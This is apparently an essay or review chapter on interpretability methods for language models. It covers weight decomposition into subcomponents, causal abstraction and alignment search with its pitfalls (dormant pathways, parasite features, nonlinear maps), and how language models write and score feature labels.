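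The retrained transcoders had a different weakness. Some that were trained on the original model's activations increased the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on the same kind of input, but by about 3 when their input contained errors from transcoders in earlier layers. Subcomponents increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every version of the test. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained this way partly learns to compensate for other transcoders' errors, which makes it a less reliable guide to the original layer.

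### More room, the same number of pieces

A longer dictionary of activation directions tends to split broad features into narrower ones. Pieces of the weights are harder to split this way because a mechanism's unneeded fragments have to be harmless when they are switched back on. If several fragments are on at once, their effects add up and the output is wrong.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the method room for between half and four times as many subcomponents as in the main experiment. The number in use, by a slightly different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. They also found that, for one kind of transcoder, 57% of the features in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents.

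The second comparison is less convincing than the first, because subcomponents from different runs rarely match closely. Across runs that differed only in their random start, the best matches had an average similarity of 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.52 for the directions they read, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.28 for whole subcomponents, where both directions have to match. Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13 for each direction and 0.01 overall, so training produces some agreement. But the features of standard transcoders agreed better, at 0.61 to 0.81.

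The method therefore gives a stable number of parts, but not the same parts each time. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many divisions may be equally faithful to a network and that no single one is correct. If so, we should prefer labels that hold across different divisions. "Attends to recent tokens" might hold even if two runs divide the attention weights somewhat differently.

### One job across several heads

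Attention layers have been difficult to divide because one head can do several things and several heads can share one job. To decide how much to take from an earlier token, a head computes a query from the current token's stream and a key from the earlier token's stream, then measures how well they match. The score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{c,c'}\big(V_c^{\top}x\big)\,\big(U_c^{\top}R_\tau U_{c'}\big)\,\big(V_{c'}^{\top}x'\big)$$

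Here $x$ and $x'$ are the streams of the current and earlier tokens, $c$ runs over the query subcomponents, and $c'$ runs over the key subcomponents. $R_\tau$ is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens. Each subcomponent reads the same direction for all heads in the layer but can write something different for each head. The middle factor measures how strongly a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent interact in a particular head at a particular distance.

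One head in the model's second layer (layer 1, counting from 0) gives most of its attention to the previous token, and other heads in the layer also attend to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which in several heads interact most strongly when the tokens are close together. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

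A single subcomponent does this, but that doesn't show that the heads share one mechanism. The two subcomponents are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, and if the heads had separate mechanisms that were always active together, the penalties would favour merging them whenever they read the same direction. The result does show that the heads use a common signal, and the label "attends to recent tokens" correctly predicts what disappears when we remove the subcomponent.

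The same query subcomponent also interacts with a second key subcomponent, which is important on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common linking words. This interaction is strongest at longer distances and directs attention to the last boundary in the text. The query subcomponent therefore takes part in two behaviours, and each behaviour's label belongs to a pair of subcomponents. This makes it hard to give each subcomponent a single label, but it is still possible to describe how they work together.

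Another query subcomponent responds to most uses of verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It usually matters only after words like "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem", because it affects attention only if a matching key subcomponent has responded to one of those words. One such key subcomponent responds to "it". Together the two detect "it is", but they also connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A better label for the pair is therefore "detects an 'it' followed by one of these verbs" rather than "detects the subject of the verb".

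### Fourteen subcomponents or 158

To study a single prediction, researchers can search for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves it. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for the prompt `<u,v`, after which the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547.

Fourteen subcomponents are enough to predict the bracket if the search removes all the others. But that set fails completely when the researchers bring back damaging combinations of the removed ones. A set chosen to withstand such combinations has 158 subcomponents.

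The larger set shows how the model might do the task. Attention in layer 1 carries information about the opening bracket forward. In layer 2, this information helps trigger a query for opening marks, and attention then carries more detail about the kind of bracket. Two subcomponents in later MLP matrices specifically raise the probability of the closing angle bracket.

The effects of removing parts from the original model support these labels. Removing the layer 2 attention output lowered the probability of a closing angle bracket to 0.02 and raised that of a closing round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer selected the right kind. Removing the two MLP subcomponents lowered the angle bracket's probability to 0.046 and shifted probability to other closing marks.

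A small set of subcomponents can give an answer a higher probability than the whole model does. For "The princess lost", six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six promote "her" but don't suppress mechanisms that would predict something else. A set of subcomponents can thus be enough to produce an answer without fully explaining why the model gives it. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the earlier work on circuits, which also removed everything outside the circuit in one fixed way.

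The arrows in these graphs have their own limits. The researchers calculate the direct influence of subcomponent $c'$ on subcomponent $c$ as

$$\text{influence}(c'\to c)=\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\,a_{c'}\,g_{c'}$$

where $a$ is a subcomponent's activation and the derivative leaves out paths through other subcomponents. This describes what a tiny change would do on one prompt. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change may do almost nothing, while removing the subcomponent altogether would do a lot. Nor can anyone run such a graph to calculate the output, because it leaves out how the influences combine. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their graphs track the flow of information and are not yet explanations of the full computation.

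### Rewriting a subcomponent by hand

A label for a piece of the weights suggests how to edit the network. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the output direction of one subcomponent with a direction that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

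They compared this edit with adapters, which are small additions to a matrix. They used gradient descent to train the adapters to produce the "o" without affecting the 20 tokens on either side. With ten training examples, an adapter had fewer side effects than the hand edit on those nearby tokens but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer side effects on both.

The hand edit works, but ordinary training works better when there are enough examples. The researchers chose their task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, so they call it cherry-picked. The comparison understates the value of the decomposition in one way, because they used the emoticon subcomponent to find the adapters' training examples. Someone without a decomposition would have had to label those examples another way.

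### Decomposing only what a task needs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so some researchers look only for the parts that handle a few chosen inputs. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents, three of which were in the first MLP layer and responded only to parts of one athlete's name. Suppressing their directions made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the prediction for the other.

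With so little data, many different subcomponents can explain the same outputs, and the data doesn't determine what they do on other text. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) solves this by training on two streams of text, the chosen inputs and ordinary text. Rank-one subcomponents have to explain the model's output on the chosen inputs, but on ordinary text a large catch-all component can account for whatever they leave unexplained. The penalty on importance applies to both streams, so training pushes the subcomponents to interfere as little as possible with text outside the target.

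In one experiment, they applied this to the same four-layer model, targeting code in CSS, a language that controls how web pages look. With about 7% of the computation the full decomposition needed, they found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these predicted CSS much like the original, with a divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tried, and the model mostly predicted "the" when given English.

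Some subcomponents had surprisingly narrow functions. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so "detects indentation" would be too broad a label. Removing that subcomponent made predictions worse on CSS but hardly affected predictions on other languages.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's clearest test used two Python conventions, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model with 85 million weights (not counting those that turn tokens into vectors and back), the method found 248 subcomponents for these two completions, some shared and some specific to one. They could erase either completion, with almost no effect on other text, by removing the subcomponents specific to it. When they decomposed the same model without the stream of ordinary text, removing the subcomponents caused large side effects.

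They then swapped the directions written by two pairs of subcomponents and rescaled them. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. It produced "np" and "pd" as before in unrelated contexts. The swap is better evidence for the labels than the erasure is, because training had rewarded subcomponents for being harmless to remove on other text but had not rewarded them for how they behaved when swapped.

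The parts were also more reproducible than in the full decomposition. When Vigouroux and Sharkey used both completions as the target in the smaller model, two runs with different random starts produced similar subcomponents, particularly in the directions they read. Of the 77 subcomponents found for both completions, 69 had a strong match when the researchers decomposed the model for one completion at a time. However, the completions are short, fixed sequences, and the researchers expect knowledge about the world to be harder to isolate. If a network has several mechanisms for the same task, the method may also assign some of them to the catch-all component and miss them.

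### Billions of weights, weaker requirements

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decompose matrices in much larger models, including Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights. They train a dictionary for the activations together with a set of rank-one matrices, pairing each dictionary entry with one matrix. Each matrix is active only when its entry is, so researchers can describe it by the feature it reads or writes. It is trained on the output of the weight matrix it helps to describe, so training doesn't require a signal from the end of the model.

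They compared this with adversarial decomposition on one matrix from each of three models. For Qwen, a language model picked out the passage that didn't belong among a piece's passages 57% of the time, compared with 22% for adversarial decomposition and 20% for guessing. Removing the pieces with the strongest effect on a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces. With adversarial decomposition it was 0.9 times as selective, which is no better than random.

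Bushnaq and colleagues warn that their method usually needs careful tuning for each new model, so another team's version may not perform as well as the method can. Still, the results are no evidence that it already works at this scale.

Cao and colleagues achieved their results without requiring that the pieces add up to the original weights or that idle pieces be removable in any combination. Adding these requirements had mixed or negative effects. But the second requirement excludes the lookup table, and a clear label for a piece doesn't replace it, since a component for one narrow group of inputs would be very easy to describe. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, so doubts about splitting may apply to both.

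They then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. In an attention head that helps the model avoid repeating a name, removing one query piece and one key piece suppressed most of the relevant attention. But the pieces contain about twelve times as many numbers as the matrices they describe. Whether that is a simple description depends on how we measure simplicity, and nobody has a principled way to measure it for a piece of a network. Bushnaq and colleagues say their own penalties lack a principled basis too.

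### Whether this is the hidden code

Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded in 1990 that a hidden code with a separate part for each proposition would seriously undermine their argument. With such a code, someone could erase one item and leave the rest intact. Vigouroux and Sharkey have roughly done this with the completions "np" and "pd". The two share many subcomponents, but each also has some of its own that the researchers could remove or exchange.

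Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and they train their subcomponents to be idle as often as possible. This assumption could have failed. If every input needed the whole network, no choice of subcomponents could have reproduced its predictions fairly well with 2% of them active. There is a stronger case that the method assumes what it is supposed to show about the number of parts and the boundaries between them, because the penalties influence both.

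The details matter less for step 2, which is the claim that no way of dividing a network yields parts that can act on some inputs while staying idle on others. The swap of "np" and "pd" is good evidence against that claim for at least one network with 85 million weights. It doesn't show that most of what the network does can be divided this way, and the full decomposition of the smaller model suggests that some supposedly idle parts still matter in combination.

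It is also doubtful that the code stores propositions. After Christensen and Smith suppressed the direction that led from Tiger Woods to golf, GPT-2 small still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. Most people would expect a single belief to support both answers. Ramsey and colleagues could fairly say that Christensen and Smith had found a one-way association rather than a belief. A functional label for that direction, however, would require only that it help supply the sport when the model reads the name.

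## Matching a network to a diagram proposed in advance

With dictionaries and weight decompositions, researchers start with a network and look for parts to label. They can also start with the labels, by drawing a box-and-arrow diagram of how a network might do a task and then searching the network for something that behaves like each box. What they find doesn't have to be a unit, a head or a piece of the weights, so the approach tests step 3 of the argument against labels. That step is the claim that a functional label is correct only if it describes a part that serves one function and can stay idle on some inputs.

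### Swapping what a box contains

The theory behind this approach is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Roughly, a diagram is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a box in the diagram always gives the same output as making the corresponding change in the network.

Take a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. One possible diagram has a box $S$ for the sum of the first two numbers and then adds the third:

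$$S=a+b,\qquad \text{output}=S+c$$

We can't tell from the network's correct answers whether it works this way, because every method of adding gives the same answers. We test the box with two inputs. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which $S$ is 3 and the output is 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), for which $S$ is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the diagram on the base input but replace the 3 in the box with the source's 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

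An interchange intervention does the same thing to the network. While the network processes the base input, we replace some aspect of its internal state with the value that aspect has on the source input. If that aspect carries $S$, the output should be 12, which neither input produces alone. Unlike setting a unit to zero, this inserts only values that the network produces on real inputs.

Suppose the network has two hidden units:

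$$h_1=3a+3b+4c,\qquad h_2=4a+4b-3c,\qquad \text{output}=\frac{7h_1+h_2}{25}$$

| State | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 51 | 18 | 15 |
| Base with the source's $h_1$ | 51 | 3 | 14.4 |
| Base with the source's $h_2$ | 21 | 18 | 6.6 |
| Base with the source's $S$ | 39 | 27 | 12 |

Neither unit holds $S$, and swapping either one gives an output the diagram doesn't predict. But $3h_1+4h_2$ always equals $25S$, and $4h_1-3h_2$ always equals $25c$. In the last row of the table, the first combination takes its source value while the second keeps its base value, and the output is exactly what the diagram predicts.

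So "$a+b$" correctly labels a direction in activation space, even though both units also carry $c$ and the network uses that direction for every sum. A defender of step 3 could rightly reply that the direction is itself a discrete part, because we can change it without changing $c$. But "discrete" then means only that some intervention can separate $S$ from the rest. A discrete part no longer has to be stored separately or sometimes unused, which are the properties distributed networks were supposed to lack.

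One successful swap could be luck, so researchers test many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{swaps after which network and diagram give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

The choice of pairs matters because if the base and the source have the same value in the box, the diagram's output doesn't change, and swapping an irrelevant part of the network will also pass the test.

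### Searching for the right direction

In the example we could calculate the direction for $S$ because we knew the weights and what they were for. For trained networks, researchers use distributed alignment search, which learns the direction by gradient descent. They choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions that the box may occupy. The search starts from that many random directions, all at right angles to one another, and for each pair of inputs it calculates a new state:

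$$h'=h_b+PP^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source states, and the columns of $P$ are the chosen directions. The formula moves the base state to the source's position along those directions and leaves it unchanged in all others. The network then continues from $h'$. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $P$ to bring the output closer to the diagram's.

In the addition network, the search should settle on $P=(0.6, 0.8)$. The source is 30 units ahead of the base along that direction, so the base state moves by 18 in $h_1$ and 24 in $h_2$, to (39, 27). The search can also be pictured as rotating activation space until one axis corresponds to the box in the diagram.

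*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that learned a task from animal psychology. The network receives two pairs of objects and must decide whether both pairs show the same relation. For example, a diamond with a square shows the same relation as a circle with a star, because the objects in each pair are different. The obvious diagram has a step that compares the objects within each pair, followed by a step that compares the two results.

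Some psychologists had argued that only a system with explicit symbols could generalise on such tasks. The trained network did generalise, but researchers couldn't match it to the diagram while they required each box to be a group of hidden units. They found the match once they rotated the space of a hidden layer. In this network, the boxes correspond to aspects of the state that are spread over shared units, much as connectionists of the 1980s expected.

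Trained networks seldom match a diagram perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes *approximate* abstraction, measured by the share of matching swaps, as the realistic aim for large networks. An imperfect score could mean that the diagram is wrong or that the network sometimes makes mistakes. If a network treats two different shapes as the same, adding this error to the diagram would improve the fit. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler diagram may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network misrepresented the shapes.

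### How alignment search scored

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared several ways of finding a diagram's boxes in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions, two-digit addition, facts about cities, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". Each task came with a diagram and pairs of inputs for testing it.

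The diagram for addition has a box for carrying the one. The base input, 17 + 25, requires a carry and gives 42. If we replace the box's value with the one it has for 30 + 47, which requires no carry, the answer should become 32.

According to the diagram for multiple-choice questions, the model first finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source question has options W to Z and the second is correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "B", the second letter in the base question. Swapping in the source's answer letter should make it answer "X".

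Mueller and colleagues tested alignment search against two methods that choose from existing parts, either the individual entries of a state (neurons) or the features of published sparse autoencoders. In both cases a learned mask decided which parts to swap. They also tried copying the whole state. These are the percentages of successful swaps in Llama, at the best layer for each method:

| Box | Alignment search | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole state |
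|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer (colours) | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Position of the answer (science) | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| A city's continent | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| A city's country | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Carrying the one | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

Alignment search had the best score in every row, but it was the only method that learned its directions from the diagram, so Mueller and colleagues treat its results as a target for the others. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer because the same procedure selected both. The features did no better overall, which is another reason to doubt that learned dictionaries are always better to work with than ordinary units. Alignment search also beat neurons on the sentences about Mary and John, which are scored by the size of the error, though only slightly for one of the two boxes.

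Some boxes in a proposed diagram are too easy to find. Copying Llama's whole state at the best layer from one multiple-choice question to another transferred the answer 100% of the time, because the whole state includes the answer. Transferring only the answer's position is harder, because the letters from the source question must not be copied with it.

The matching fails most clearly for carrying the one. Gemma's scores were no better than chance, and Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that these models may have nothing that corresponds to this box in the diagram, or that they may store the carry in a form that no set of directions can capture.

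*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries from one team, which added nonlinear functions to alignment search during training. At the best layer in Llama, these functions raised the score for a city's country from 64% to as much as 79% and the score for its continent from 83% to 89%. The simpler version still reached only 65% on carrying the one. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method may learn to compute the variable on its own, in which case a high score would not show that the model computes it.

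### A pathway that is normally dormant

Alignment search can go wrong even without curved functions. Makelov and colleagues show how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), using a network with a single input $x$ and three hidden units. The first unit copies $x$, but nothing later depends on it. The second is always zero, although the output would respond strongly if it weren't. The third copies $x$ and does all the work:

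$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad \text{output}=2h_2+h_3$$

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit gives the state (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Swapping along the diagonal between the first two units gives the state (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. The first unit's value differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the diagonal swap adds half of that difference to the second unit. Judged by accuracy alone, the diagonal matches $x$ as well as the third unit, which is the one the network uses.

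Makelov and colleagues propose checks for such cases. One drops the part of a direction that has no effect on the output and swaps along what remains. In this network, dropping the first unit leaves only the second, which is zero on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing. Another tests whether the remaining part varies much on ordinary inputs.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a correct direction may also contain a part that doesn't affect later layers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises this reply as the claim that a faithful representation needn't be at right angles to everything that doesn't affect the rest of the network.

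In the addition network, for example, the direction for $S$ is at 45 degrees to the direction that determines the output, so part of it has no effect on the output. If we remove that part as a correction, a correct match becomes wrong. Swapping along what remains copies the source's whole answer, so the output is 15 instead of 12.

Wu and colleagues are right that an ignored component doesn't show that a direction is illusory. But the diagonal in the three-unit network still doesn't correctly describe how that network computes. The swap there creates the state (3, 2, 1), which the network never reaches by itself because its second unit is always zero. In the addition network, by contrast, the swap creates (39, 27), which the network would reach by itself on the input (4, 5, 3).

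Grant and colleagues generalise this distinction in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). They call a pathway hidden if it is inactive on a network's ordinary states in a given context but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. Interventions often create unusual states, some of which are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), harmless cases are hard to tell from harmful ones because nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

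### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) suggest comparing every learned swap with copying the whole state at the same place, which requires no learning. This comparison exposes the misleading result in one of Makelov and colleagues' examples from a real language model. Swapping along a learned direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying the layer's whole output slightly increased it.

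Copying part of a network's state can change the output more than copying the whole state. Suppose the output is the sum of two units and the source differs from the base by (1, 0). Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction 22.5 degrees from the first unit, towards the second, raises it by about 1.21. Swapping along the direction at right angles to that one lowers it by about 0.21, and copying the whole state combines both effects. Alignment search can therefore increase its effect by leaving out directions that counteract the change in output.

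In fourteen models with up to 32 billion weights, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that alignment search with its usual training goal had a larger effect than copying the whole state on almost all tasks, when applied to the last state before the output. For a movie review in a small Qwen model, the effect was three times as large. When they changed the goal to aim for the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

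An effect larger than the whole state's shows that training has exaggerated it, but not whether the direction is the right one. The diagonal in the three-unit network passes this comparison because its effect exactly equals that of the whole state. The direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful in the same language model fails it, with an effect of 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole residual vector. Accuracy scores like the benchmark's can miss an excess altogether, because once the answer has changed, a larger effect doesn't raise the score.

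### Any network, any diagram

Alignment search allows only rotations, but the general theory of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear maps between a network's state and the boxes in the diagram. Geiger and colleagues use a small circuit that does the task with two pairs of objects to show why such maps are a worry. One part of the circuit checks whether the first pair matches, and the other calculates the final answer directly from all four objects. The output copies that answer, so the check on the first pair has no effect on it.

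The second pair matches exactly when these two parts have the same value, so we can still work out whether it matches. The circuit's states therefore translate perfectly into the states of the diagram that compares each pair separately. If every such translation is allowed, the circuit implements that diagram. But setting a value in the circuit wouldn't be enough to change the box for the first pair. We would have to rewrite how the circuit calculates its final answer.

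Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. With unrestricted maps, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task, under four further assumptions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
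- The network has enough layers and units, in a suitable order, to assign to the algorithm's steps.

The addition task shows roughly why this works. Since every input leaves a different state, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the state. The map could then split each state into a value for $S$ and a code for the whole input. Swapping in the source's $S$ pairs an $S$ of 9 with the code for (1, 2, 3), a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can assign this combination to some state for which the network happens to output 12. The match would then be perfect even though the map had done the addition.

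The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made similar objections to loose definitions of computation in 1988 and 1992. Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice. They tried to match Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights to a diagram for sentences like the one about Mary and John, with one box for the order in which the names recur. Using curved maps, they matched the diagram with 100% accuracy even to models with random weights, which can't do the task.

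Restricting the maps to rotations gave more sensible results. As the largest of these models learned the task, the rotations' accuracy rose roughly in line with its performance, whereas the most complicated curved maps were almost perfectly accurate throughout. The curved maps failed when test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training, so they had partly memorised the names. The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

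### Two directions that don't belong together

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues argue that even a linear map can match a network to a diagram it doesn't implement. They start with an absurd diagram in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model of English works this way. But a model may have one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that makes plural verbs more likely. If a linear map connects the two, changing the gender changes the verb.

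The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They found one for this diagram in Pythia-1b by applying a rotation and then linearly stretching just two dimensions, and it worked on sentences they had not used for training. They also prove that parasite features can arise with rotations alone, though under stricter conditions.

That diagram is implausible, but a diagram of addition could plausibly include a box for carrying the one. This step had not been found in Llama using rotations, but with the slightly more flexible map, a swap changed the tens digit as the diagram predicts. The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map used, and Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed two random dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%. So Llama hardly needed the map's two dimensions for addition, although another part of the network might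 have compensated for their loss.

The arrangement of the states also suggested a parasite. One direction separated sums that require a carry from those that don't, and moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. The states for ordinary sums all lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, and the swap pushed them out of it. In true subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the states for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce matching verbs.

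Sutter and colleagues could also connect the difference between sums with and without a carry to changes other than ten, so the map is even less likely to have found the model's own carrying mechanism. Mueller and colleagues hoped that more complex maps would find the carry. A more complex map did produce the right swaps, but probably without finding a carry, so a high score on the benchmark wouldn't necessarily be progress.

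### More than one diagram fits

Even with a legitimate map, the explanation may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways of explaining a network: finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting it, or proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. In their experiments, the first approach found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. The second found several algorithms that matched the same network, and one algorithm that matched different subspaces of it.

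The small networks above illustrate the last two findings. In the addition network, swapping along the direction that determines the output gives the source's total of 15. This matches a diagram with the single box "$a+b+c$" just as well as the earlier swap matches the diagram with the box "$a+b$". In the three-unit network, the box "$x$" matches both the third unit and the diagonal that uses the dormant unit. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that, in causal abstraction, exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish which part of the network represents each box.

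The two diagrams of the addition network are compatible, since a state that carries $a+b$ and $c$ in separate directions also carries their sum. We can use whichever diagram suits our question, just as a broad dictionary feature and its narrower successors may both deserve labels. The two matches for $x$ are a more serious problem, because only one of them is the route by which the input normally affects the output. We can't tell which one from a perfect accuracy score, but we can from ablation. Setting the third unit to zero makes the output zero on every input, while setting the first two to zero changes nothing.

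Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique, and refer to a framework that tests explanations against several complementary criteria. That seems the right response when diagrams are compatible. But when two explanations predict different results from an experiment, researchers should run the experiment and reject the explanation whose prediction fails.

### Which maps to allow

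A match between a network and a diagram is informative only if it could have failed, so researchers have to restrict the map between them. Requiring each box to be a group of units is too strict, as seen in the network that compared pairs of objects, but allowing every reversible map is too loose, so researchers usually compromise by allowing only rotations. It is an open question whether anything justifies this choice besides the assumption that networks represent things as directions.

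One reason to look for directions first is that heads and MLP layers start by taking weighted sums of the activations they receive, so they can pick out a direction in a single step. Extracting information from a curved arrangement usually takes further computation. This doesn't prove that a network uses directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols and stored each symbol's identity in a direction and its position in the *size* of the activity along that direction, so a rotation can't separate the two. As of August 2025, they knew of no large pretrained language model in which a box in a causal diagram had turned out to need a curved map.

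In the 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues conclude that the choice of map has to depend on the case. Someone with good reason to expect linear representations can require linear maps. Others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed standard for how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Rotations seem informative to Sutter and colleagues because the accuracy of these maps follows the model's own performance, but they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

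Other requirements don't depend on how a network represents things. A map should work on inputs unlike its training inputs, which excludes maps that memorise names. It should fail on a network with random weights, and on absurd diagrams such as the one that derives the verb from the subject's gender. The swapped states should be states the network reaches on ordinary inputs, and removing the matched part should damage the ability that the diagram explains. None of these tests is enough by itself. Parasite features work on new sentences and may produce states that the network reaches on other inputs, and spare components can hide the effect of a removal. But a false match is much less likely to pass all the tests than to reach high accuracy on swaps.

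The direction for $a+b$ in the addition network passes. It works for every choice of numbers, swapping along it produces states that ordinary inputs also produce, and the network can't add without it. The two dimensions for carrying the one in Llama are just as easy to isolate and swap, but they fail because Llama adds almost as well without them. So a label isn't correct just because the part it names can be separated from the rest. The addition network also shows that a label can be correct even if the part has no units of its own and is never idle.

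## How words are attached to parts and checked

The two dimensions in Llama that seemed to handle carrying the one had a clear name but were probably the wrong part. Researchers can also find a real part and give it the wrong name. This is more likely when they start with a dictionary or a decomposition of the weights, because those methods produce parts without names. A transcoder with 30 million features has far too many for people to label, so language models write most of the labels and usually check them too.

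### From examples to a label

OpenAI published the first version of this procedure in 2023. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what activates a unit in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A simulator, also a language model, then used the explanation to predict the unit's activation on each token in a set of passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average score of only 0.160 for a sample of 400 units.

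Current procedures also involve collecting examples, proposing a label and testing it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their decomposed model over its training text and kept up to 30 passages for each subcomponent, each centred on a token where the subcomponent's causal importance was above 0.1. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro these passages, along with the subcomponent's location, how often it is active, and the input tokens and predicted next tokens that most often accompany it. Gemini returned an eight-word label and a short account of its reasoning. They labelled only the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents this way, because rarer ones had too few examples to label reliably.

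To score a label, researchers usually give it to a language model with passages that played no part in writing it. In detection, the model says whether the part is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model says whether the marked tokens fit the label. A common score is balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac12\big(\text{share of active passages accepted}+\text{share of inactive passages rejected}\big)$$

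Guessing scores 0.5. Scoring labels costs much more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 to label 540 features of a small Llama model and about $45 to score the labels. In a widely used benchmark described in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the score is the share of held-out passages that the model classifies correctly. A high score doesn't guarantee a good dictionary, since the partly random autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested scored almost as well as ordinary ones.

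### Scoring well without the label

Chen found that some of these tests can be passed without the label. Chen looked at fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, using examples from Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features. Language models that read the labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marked tokens reached 0.969.

The rule works because the software places more marks in inactive passages than in active ones. In an active passage, it marks only the tokens with fairly strong activations, 1.9 on average. In an inactive passage, it marks random tokens, 3.6 on average, because it sets their number by counting every active token in the active passages, including weak ones. Chen's rule had an advantage because it used the number of marks in the inactive passages. A version without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 new features,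 compared with 0.844 for the language models.

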